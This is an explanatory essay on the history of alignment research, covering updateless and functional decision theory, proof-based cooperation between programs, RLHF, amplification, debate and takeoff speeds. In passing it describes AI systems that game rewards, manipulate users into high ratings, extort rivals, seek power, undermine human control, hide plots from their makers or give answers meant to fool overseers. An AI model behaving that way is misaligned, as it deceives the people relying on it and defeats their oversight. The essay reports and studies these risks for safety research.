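Dai wrote the puzzle as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 either way. S pays because it never discards the tails branch. Paying can be worthwhile even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega is correct with probability q, being a payer raises the chance of winning the prize on tails by 2q − 1, so paying is worthwhile when 0.5 × 10,000 × (2q − 1) > 50, or q > 0.505.

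According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay on heads, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked in advance. An AI of this kind has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, and safety researchers don't want AIs to have such reasons. People can sometimes commit themselves to paying by signing a contract that fines them for refusing, but Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game too late to sign one.

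One reader replied by proposing a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so you should refuse if p is more than about one third. UDT can handle this example because the agent can make the same calculation, but the answer now depends on how likely the agent thought various strange beings were before it met any of them, and an agent that never updates must keep using those starting probabilities.

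A symmetrical version of the puzzle favors paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the opposite result. People who pay gain $9,900 every time, while people who refuse gain nothing. This is a good argument for caring about what you would have done in other circumstances, but it does not settle Nesov's case, in which a person who is asked for the money and pays ends up poorer.

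Some of this thinking had appeared before LessWrong existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* credits Joshua Von Korff with a rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and a commenter on Nesov's post noted that he had also devised a form of the mugging, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007. Dai looked for which standard assumption fails in the mugging. In November 2009 he discussed a paper by Paolo Ghirardato, who had listed axioms that hold exactly when an agent maximises expected utility and updates in the usual Bayesian way. Dai showed that the mugging violates one of them.

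### From acts to policies

In February 2010 Dai corrected a flaw in his first version. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. The original S considers only the input it has received, so neither copy can tell whether A or B is better without knowing what the other will do. If they reason the same way, both may choose A and get nothing.

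The remedy is to choose a complete policy, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put it as a formula. For each policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent carries out f, as judged before it has received any input. It picks the policy f* with the highest value. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X), the action that the policy lists for X. In the example of the copies, "1 takes A, 2 takes B" is a policy, and it beats any policy that gives both copies the same letter.

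The agent still reacts to what it sees, since a policy can list different actions for different inputs. But no real machine could compare all the policies for a problem of realistic size. With two possible outputs, there are 1,024 policies for ten possible inputs and about 10^30 for a hundred. UDT in this form is therefore useful only as a standard for judging decisions.

Dai was also unsure what to do about other agents. In the comments on his 2009 post, he imagined two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. He thought the designers would want their AIs to defect, which seemed to require an ugly exception in the algorithm. He then suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted, which a reader named "pass the buck" decision theory.

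### Programs that read each other's code

The forum made more progress on the case where the code is visible. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The forum post *Loebian cooperation, version 2* discusses this game. A program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. When both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither could do better by switching. But this is fragile because two versions in different notations will defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each runs the other running itself, and neither ever finishes.

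Vladimir Slepnev's solution had each program look for a mathematical proof about the other. He posted an early attempt in *AI cooperation in practice*, warning that the proof was "probably wrong or incomplete", and other readers checked it. Forum members later learned that economists and computer scientists already studied such games under the name "program equilibrium", and that the identical-code trick dated from the 1980s. One contributor to *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* admitted to "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

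The proof-based approach was still new enough to merit a paper. LaVictoire announced the paper in a forum post, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and traced it to LessWrong discussions of decision theory and to MIRI's April 2013 workshop. In the paper, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit Slepnev with the central result, which concerns a program they call FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

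It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems possible that both fail to find a proof and defect. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. The theorem states that if the axioms prove "□φ implies φ", where □φ means "there is a proof of φ", then they prove φ itself. The axioms therefore prove this implication only for sentences that they also prove outright. This is surprising, because one might expect to be able to prove "if there is a proof of it, then it is true" for any sentence.

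Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates. So □A implies B, and in the same way □B implies A. Both facts follow from reading the code.
2. If there is a proof of "A and B", then there is a proof of each part, so both programs cooperate. Hence □(A and B) implies (A and B).
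3. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of "A and B".

Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. The argument does not depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate too. Even a version that checks every proof only up to some length works if the limit is high enough, although it may be extremely slow.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it could score 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a serious fault and designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. For this extra check, PrudentBot has to assume that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. FairBot, for instance, defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system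 can prove everything, so PrudentBot can show that no such proof exists only by assuming consistency.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against itself in another notation | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
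| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Two of the paper's six authors wrote software that confirmed the results. The group did not find a best program for the game, and it ran into several obstacles even in defining "best."

People still work on program equilibrium. In February 2026 the AI safety podcast AXRP released an episode on it, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One speaker recalled a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants wrote programs that searched the opponent's code for a string that amounted to a promise to cooperate. This approach is closer to the fragile identical-code trick than to FairBot, but the speaker thought such hacks were better than nothing for a program without much computing power.

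### Functional decision theory and its critics

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory, MIRI's variant of UDT, to academic philosophers. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. A copy or a predictor may be computing the same function, so the agent chooses the output that would have the best results everywhere the function is computed.

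The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traced the theory to the view that a choice is rational if people who make it fare better. In one of the theory's test cases, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see the million dollars, so taking both boxes guarantees you an extra $1,000. But almost everyone who finds the million there is the kind of person who takes only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that taking one box is rational because people who do so end up richer. A defender of causal decision theory says these one-boxers are irrational people whom the predictor has rewarded.

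Academic critics have pressed the point with harsher cases. Suppose you must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free but contains a bomb that you can see and that will certainly kill you. A predictor that errs only once in 10^24 cases put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and die. The critics find this absurd because you know everything relevant about your situation and are giving up your life for the sake of situations you are not in.

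Defenders reply that you should judge the policy in advance. People who always go left save $100 nearly every time and die once in 10^24 cases. Going left is the better policy if you would not pay $100 to avoid a risk that small, that is, if you value your life at less than $10^26. Some add that the predictor may have simulated you to make its forecast, so you cannot be sure you are the real person rather than the simulation.

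Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether rationality is a property of single acts or of policies, and more examples are unlikely to settle that. The defenders' position is most convincing for someone designing an AI, because the designer chooses a policy before anything has happened, and much weaker as advice to a person already looking at the bomb.

A more technical objection is that nobody has defined when two systems compute "the same function". If one calculator prints answers in black and another in red, most people would say they perform the same calculation. But it is unclear how much more two systems can differ and still count as the same, and the theory's recommendations depend on the answer. In a comment on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a recent critique by a blogger, one defender argued that proofs can help. If you can prove that moving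 a program from a red room to a blue one never changes its behaviour, you can treat your twin in the other room as making your decision. This works for near-copies but helps little with two people who merely think alike, and some defenders accept that such judgements are partly subjective, as a Bayesian's starting probabilities are. Philosophers have also complained that the forum's theories are less precise than causal and evidential decision theory, and therefore hard to assess.

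*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise in which paying Omega is a way of cooperating with your past self, who would have wanted to make the deal. On this view, people can keep an ordinary decision theory, add a separate reason to honour commitments they would have made, and still act exactly as the forum's theories recommend.

### Dai's second thoughts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought MIRI had perhaps made a mistake in presenting functional decision theory as a clear advance, and that academics might have been more interested in how many new problems this line of thought had exposed. He listed seven, and as far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them.

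One problem arises when agents with different decision theories interact. Suppose 90 per cent of a population follow UDT and 10 per cent follow causal decision theory, nobody can tell which is which, and they meet at random in Prisoner's Dilemmas with the payoffs given earlier. The UDT agents cooperate, because their partner is usually another UDT agent who is reasoning the same way. They average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points. The causal agents always defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents are right to cooperate, since they would get only 1 point each if they all defected, but the causal agents still score higher. This is awkward for anyone who defends UDT on the grounds that its followers do better.

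Another problem concerns selfishness. Most people care especially about themselves, here and now. Before Omega copies you, you may want both copies to do well, but afterwards each copy would rather have the money itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming fixed preferences about the whole world that give no special place to "me". That may suit an AI whose designers can choose its preferences, but it leaves out something that people seem to value. People also cannot inspect their own source code, so it is unclear how they could apply the theory even if they accepted it.

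In 2026 Slepnev attributed his doubts about the work's relevance to today's AI to an allergy to overselling. He has less reason than most to belittle the work, since the cooperation paper rests on his proof. FairBot has to read its opponent's code and prove theorems about it, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. The threads had more effect on MIRI, which spent years on this kind of research.

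### A critic of the Institute's plan

Dai shared the Singularity Institute's fears about AI but doubted its plan, which was for a small team to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it. He questioned the plan repeatedly between 2011 and 2013. In September 2011 he asked for backup plans in case a self-improving AI turned out to be easy to build. In May 2012 he asked how anyone could ensure that a Friendly AI team "will be sane enough", and that July he wondered whether people should work on security instead. In August 2013 he wrote about the last stage of MIRI's plan and how it looked to outsiders. He also questioned the plan's critics in a 2012 post titled "Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)".

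Dai's criticism rested on a low opinion of how well anyone reasons about strategy and philosophy. The Institute's plan required a handful of people, perhaps including one philosopher, to get both right. Most of the forum supported the plan when Dai was criticising it, and he was still arguing the point with Richard Ngo in 2026.

Dai thought philosophy belonged on the list of safety problems because an AI may act on whatever answers its designers give it. His January 2010 post shows how much can depend on one such answer. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are complex, and many readers assumed that a good future would have to be complex too. Dai pointed out that most of the things people value do not grow with the resources available, and that the few that do could come to dominate a future with vast resources. A superintelligence that pursued only those few could achieve nearly all possible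 value if the parts of human value simply add up. It might destroy most of what people care about if they combine in some other way, and a designer could not use engineering skill to find out which is true.

Dai came to doubt that people could answer enough of these questions one at a time. He mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. A good account of philosophical reasoning might let people build an AI that is competent at it.

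Others think people could first build a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down, and settle the deep philosophical questions later with its help. When a reader suggested this to Dai in 2025, Dai warned that the people controlling such an AI might hold confident but mistaken moral views. The reader agreed that this was a drawback, perhaps the only major one, but thought it was easier to solve than Dai did.

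### Legible and illegible problems

That exchange took place under Dai's post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (4 November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well release one with serious problems they do not understand.

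Suppose a company knows that its new model sometimes leaks private data, but not that it reasons badly about ethics. It would hold the model back for two years to fix the leaks. If an outside researcher fixes them in a month, the company releases the model 23 months earlier, and everyone else has 23 fewer months to discover its flawed ethical reasoning. Work on the leaks, the legible problem, has then done harm, much as capabilities research does by making AI systems more able. Dai concluded that the most valuable thing a researcher can do is make illegible problems legible, which he considered almost as good as solving them.

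The idea came to Wei Dai as he woke up one morning, trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had been calling for more philosophers in the field for years, but he realised that he wanted them to work on the problems nobody else could see.

Dai had tried to anticipate an objection from Paul Christiano's defence of research on training models with human feedback. The objection was that work on today's obvious problems may teach people what they need to know to solve the obscure ones later. Dai replied that there may be problems even less legible than those, which would be safer and more valuable to work on.

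The argument is weaker where it assumes that leaders will stop when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter saw no sign that they do. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, produced the outburst known as the "MechaHitler" incident. This is only one case, and it concerns a customer's decision to buy rather than a company's decision to release, but the failure was highly visible. If leaders go ahead regardless, solving a legible problem makes the AI safer without hastening its release. The same commenter suspected that many illegible problems are neglected for good reason, and asked for examples.

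Dai answered five days later with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain. They include the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously. He admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about ever explaining all of them to the people who matter, but saw one reason for hope in future AI advisers, who might understand them. Many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai counts AI's competence at philosophy among the problems that are still illegible.

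## How did Paul Christiano get from forum posts to training methods and oversight?

Paul Christiano started posting on LessWrong in 2010, while he was an undergraduate studying mathematics. That December he proposed running a possibly hostile AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data it cannot read. The AI could then affect the world only through output its owners chose to decrypt. In a second post he considered how people could use such an AI if nobody could trust it. His example was mathematical proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Most of his later work concerns a version of the same problem, how to get honest help from a machine that is cleverer than the people using it.

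### A goal defined by long reflection

The Singularity Institute wanted a goal that a superintelligent AI could pursue without disaster, and nobody knew how to write one down. Bostrom had given the name "indirect normativity" to a way round this. As EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains, the designer specifies the AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In April 2012 Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a mathematical definition, which works roughly like this:

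1. Take detailed measurements of one person's brain, and find the simplest mathematical model that fits them. The model defines how that person would respond to any experience.
2. Imagine the modelled person in a virtual room with an unlimited supply of time and computing power. They can think for thousands of years, consult copies of themselves and run any experiment that a computer can simulate.
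3. When they are ready, they write down the definition of a number. It may refer to anything, including events in the real world. The AI's goal is to make this number as large as possible.

The AI only has to reason about what the person would probably write, without running any of this, and it can start on weak hardware. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as a human could do this reasoning about as well as a human can, perhaps by watching people or asking them questions.

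One forum reader thought the field finally had "a viable attack" on Friendly AI, but he worried about how intelligent the person had to be, since a village fool would fail. Another found it superficial to hand the problem to an army of imaginary people when real people could try to solve it now. A third objection came from the forum's work on decision theory. If the person in the room tries to predict the AI, the AI's behaviour may influence what the person writes, so the AI could steer them towards a number that is easy to increase. Someone replied that the person should begin by ignoring the AI.

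Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he claimed it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to catastrophe if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

The person in the room had far more time than any real person, so nobody could collect examples of their answers to train a machine on. Christiano's next version required only a few days of thought at a time. It defined his considered judgment about a question as the answer he would reach in that time with the help of an oracle, which would answer any further question with his considered judgment about it. In January 2016 he retold this as a story about a man called Hugh, who owns a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on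 without limit. Christiano called the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with the name.

### Prosaic AI alignment

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AI, a system that can do what people do but is built with known methods, such as deep learning (training large neural networks on data), without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that AI would be developed this way at more than 10 per cent. He thought that was enough to justify the focus, because such an AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and leave little time to prepare.

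Christiano gave the example of an automated company that a very capable AI runs for profit. The AI might start by selling cheaper widgets and go on to influence government policy or extort rivals. The shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the AI's hardware and reward signal. Developers knew how to train an AI to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit, but not how to train it to do what the shareholders really wanted.

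Christiano argued against waiting until such an AI exists to study it, because most of what researchers would learn by waiting would not change the problem much. Even if the right approach depended entirely on some unknown detail, they could bet on the most likely possibility. If that possibility had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

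Christiano disagreed here with Yudkowsky and many of his colleagues at MIRI, who thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence before building powerful AI. Christiano thought nobody could be confident that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, he wanted strong evidence soon, because the world would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems. He had worked on MIRI's kind of problem when he co-wrote the paper on cooperation by proof, but by 2018 he had told Yudkowsky that work on decision theory or tiling agents looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He also thought that a safety project that gave up large-scale machine learning would have very little chance of beating Google to powerful AI.

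Christiano was right about the kind of AI companies would build. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and most safety researchers in industry work on aligning them directly. Being right about this does not show that the alignment problem has a solution.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to work on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), his best-known paper, came out that June. He wrote it with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, and they developed the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

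In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Somebody has to define the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and very hard for scrambling an egg. People can often recognise a good result even if they cannot define or demonstrate one, but the program may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody can watch it all. Christiano and his co-authors therefore trained a second program to predict what people would like, and had it do most of the judging. Their method has four steps:

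1. The policy, a neural network that chooses actions, attempts the task. The computer cuts recordings of its attempts into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they are impossible to compare. The computer tends to pick pairs whose outcome it finds hardest to predict.
3. A reward model, which is another neural network, learns to give each moment of a clip a score that fits the person's choices.
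4. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can. It produces new clips as it improves, people compare some of them, and all the steps carry on side by side.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The reward model's probability that a person will prefer the first is

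P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. If R₁ is greater than R₂ by 1, the formula gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The computer then adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice a person made. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and about 1.31 if they choose the second, and the larger penalty moves the scores further. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes get even obvious choices wrong. That lowers the 73 per cent to about 71.

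The team tested the method on simulated robots and old Atari video games, and hid the real score from the program.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 for each task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each game | Substantial learning on most games, but not past the first level of Q*bert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
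| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time |

The last three behaviours better demonstrate the method's purpose, because nobody had written a reward for them. The method was also cheap. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

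The experiments also produced a small example of the problem that worries safety researchers, in which a program maximises a predicted reward that differs from the real one. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the aim of Pong, a simple tennis game. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this.

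In their interview, Patel said that Christiano "helped invent" RLHF, which is closer to the truth than the written introduction's claim that he invented it. Other researchers had learned rewards from human rankings for years, and the 2017 team acknowledged that its algorithm followed the same basic approach as one from 2012. The team made the approach work with deep learning, on much harder tasks and at a price that companies could easily afford. From 2019 Christiano and others at OpenAI applied it to language models, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT in 2022, and researchers still argue about whether RLHF hastened the development of dangerous AI.

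### One question in many parts

RLHF works only if a person can tell which of two results is better. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transit system. Nobody can judge the design at a glance, and its effects may take ten years to appear. The city could reward the AI for user satisfaction, but a capable AI might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification was Christiano's answer. He published the main paper on it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, a future co-founder of Anthropic. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, started from a person H and a model X. H receives a question, divides it into smaller questions, gives these to copies of X, and combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the answers that H and the copies produced together. If X₀ is the untrained model,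 each round has the form

Xₙ₊₁ = imitation of (H assisted by copies of Xₙ).

Christiano and colleagues worked through the choice between two transit designs. H might divide it up as follows:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes or groups of passengers does each serve badly?
  - How many people will use it, and can its busiest sections carry them?
  - How often will there be delays?
- Which design costs less?
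  - What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ?
  - What will maintenance cost over the years?
  - How much disruption will construction cause?
- What could go wrong with each design?

Copies of X can keep dividing these questions until the parts are small enough to look up or estimate. H still has to make value judgments when the answers come back, such as how much extra delay to accept for a lower cost. The model learns those judgments along with the facts because it imitates the final answers.

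In the first round, X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. In the second round, X can answer easy questions, so H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. If H asks X five smaller questions each time and X imitates H perfectly, X does the work of one person after the first round, 6 after the second, 31 after the third and 3,906 after the sixth.

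This is a version of Hugh's machine that developers could try to build. It also keeps the central idea of the 2012 proposal, that nobody writes down the goal and the answer is whatever a person would conclude with much more thought than one person can give.

The experiments were much more modest than the transit example. A hand-written program, rather than a person, divided the questions in five mathematical puzzles. In one, X had to work out where an item would end up after the same reshuffling of 64 items was repeated many times. To find the item's position after four shuffles, the program divided the question into where it would be after two and where two more would take it from there. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the puzzle, while the other model needed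 tens of millions of correct answers. Training X took about twice as much computing per question.

The results show that a model can learn this way without an outside source of correct answers. The team acknowledged that they do not show whether people can divide real problems into parts. Christiano and his co-authors thought people probably could, because organisations often do better than individuals, and copies of a model would work together without office politics. The copies do not have to be efficient either, because the model can learn from ten of them if they do even slightly better than one.

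### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubted that the method would keep an AI aligned as it grew more capable. In a 2018 exchange, he recalled Christiano describing people who each work for one day and pass questions to one another, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese. If the symbols are an order for a restaurant meal, the man's taste in food does not affect the order, because he does not know what he is ordering. Yudkowsky argued that kind and honest workers likewise cannot make a system kind and honest if it does things that none of them understand.

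Yudkowsky offered a test case in which helpers arrive knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. Together they have to invent an advanced technique for training neural networks, which requires calculus. He could not see how they would succeed except by following rules they did not understand, and then none of them could tell whether the system was using the technique for good or ill.

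Christiano answered that he had never claimed a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, an AI becomes misaligned because something in its training pushes it that way. He planned to start with weak agents that were not misaligned, combine them in a way that made them more capable without introducing misalignment, and repeat. He agreed that the plan would fail if the combination could become more capable only through dangerous optimisation. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

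Yudkowsky's other main objection was about side effects. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, but Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI would probably have to be more capable than a person to imitate one exactly. Christiano agreed, and said he was relying instead on an overseer that is smarter than the model and can examine its reasoning, and on a way to find the situations in which the model would behave worst. Both were hard problems, and he said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible.

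The exchange clarified the dispute but didn't settle it. Christiano explained what would have to be true for amplification to work, but he had little evidence that it was true. Yudkowsky had a good argument that a system can escape the control of its parts, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that every way of combining them must fail. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

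### Debate

Debate is another way to help a person judge something they could not work out alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and only that agent earns the reward. Suppose the first agent says one transit design is cheaper. The second replies that the estimate leaves out a tunnel, and the judge only has to check whether it does. The method depends on the hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

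The three compared this with a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. A judge who can only check a single written argument can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Listening to two perfect debaters lets the judge solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most experts believe is far larger. PSPACE includes problems like working out who will win a complicated board game, where every move has many possible replies.

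"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. This shows that opponents can guide a weak judge to the right answer, but human judges, unlike an image classifier, can get tired or be swayed by a confident tone.

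Other researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, have taken up the idea. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) describes how a company might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant will not sabotage its work. The argument depends on four claims: the AI has become good at debate, AIs that are good at debate are mostly honest, this AI will stay honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. The paper also lists the problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was convincing.

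The human judge remains a weak point, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests. For that study, a language model wrote speeches from two plans, one that fixed the evidence and the conclusion and another that controlled only the style. This design lets researchers separate the effect of good evidence from that of skilful wording.

### What training uses now

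RLHF is no longer the only training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers still use human preferences to shape how a chatbot answers, but they now use other models to make many of the comparisons between answers. For agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, given for instance when a program passes its tests or another model approves the result. No leading developer is known to train its main models by amplification as the 2018 paper described it, although developers commonly use AI to assist human judges.

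Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) that the industry trains its agents "to get as much reward as they can". He believed this could teach them to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks, and thought recent incidents had made the danger more than theoretical. The danger resembles the one posed by the automated company in his 2016 argument. The alignment researcher Alex Turner had objected to that argument in a comment, saying that reward changes how a program thinks but does not have to become its goal. Christiano agreed that a program can earn a high reward without aiming for it, but he saw a huge gap between that fact and knowing how to choose rewards that make a program do what people want.

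### How quickly will it happen?

Christiano's approach also depends on having time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely and gave a checkable definition of one. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes more than 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent, so the world would already be changing extraordinarily fast before the most powerful systems arrived.

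Christiano's main argument was that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the best one. An AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would still be enormously valuable, so companies would use it and economic growth would speed up before superintelligence arrived. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, because human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build anything like nuclear power stations. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for that kind of usefulness. Because developers are trying to make AI useful, its usefulness should increase more smoothly.

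Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021 and disagreed with most of it. He accepted that weaker systems always come first, but not that they have a comparable effect. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, contained many of the ideas of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. An AI that could hide all of a plot from its makers could act, but one that could hide only 95 per cent of it would have a reason to wait. He also expected regulation to keep AI from having much effect on economic statistics, and in his main scenario economic growth stays at about 5 per cent until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

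The speed of takeoff affects which research makes sense. If takeoff is slow, researchers can try methods such as RLHF on weaker systems, see them fail and improve them. In a fast takeoff, a method may have to work the first time anyone uses it on a dangerous system, which favours the deeper theory that MIRI wanted.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano inherited the gradualist side of an argument that Robin Hanson began with Yudkowsky in 2008, and added new reasons for it. The word "slow" caused some confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that Christiano meant a smooth takeoff, which may well finish at an earlier date because useful AI speeds up the research along the way.

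The world economy has not yet doubled in four years or in one, so the dispute is unresolved. But Christiano's forecasts have become much more abrupt. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If that happened, the economy might well double in one year without first completing a four-year doubling, which would make his 2018 prediction wrong.

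### From OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 to work on more theoretical questions, and that spring he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. In December, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's first major report. It addressed how to get a model to reveal what it has learned when people cannot check, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge.

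Their example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the screen looks exactly as before. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, because it has to predict everything that happens in the vault. The owners trained it to answer questions by rewarding answers they believed were correct. This would reward the AI for saying what it knows to be true, but also for saying what a person watching the screen would believe. These answers differ only when something has fooled the person. More training examples of the usual kind do not help, because people can label only the cases they understand.

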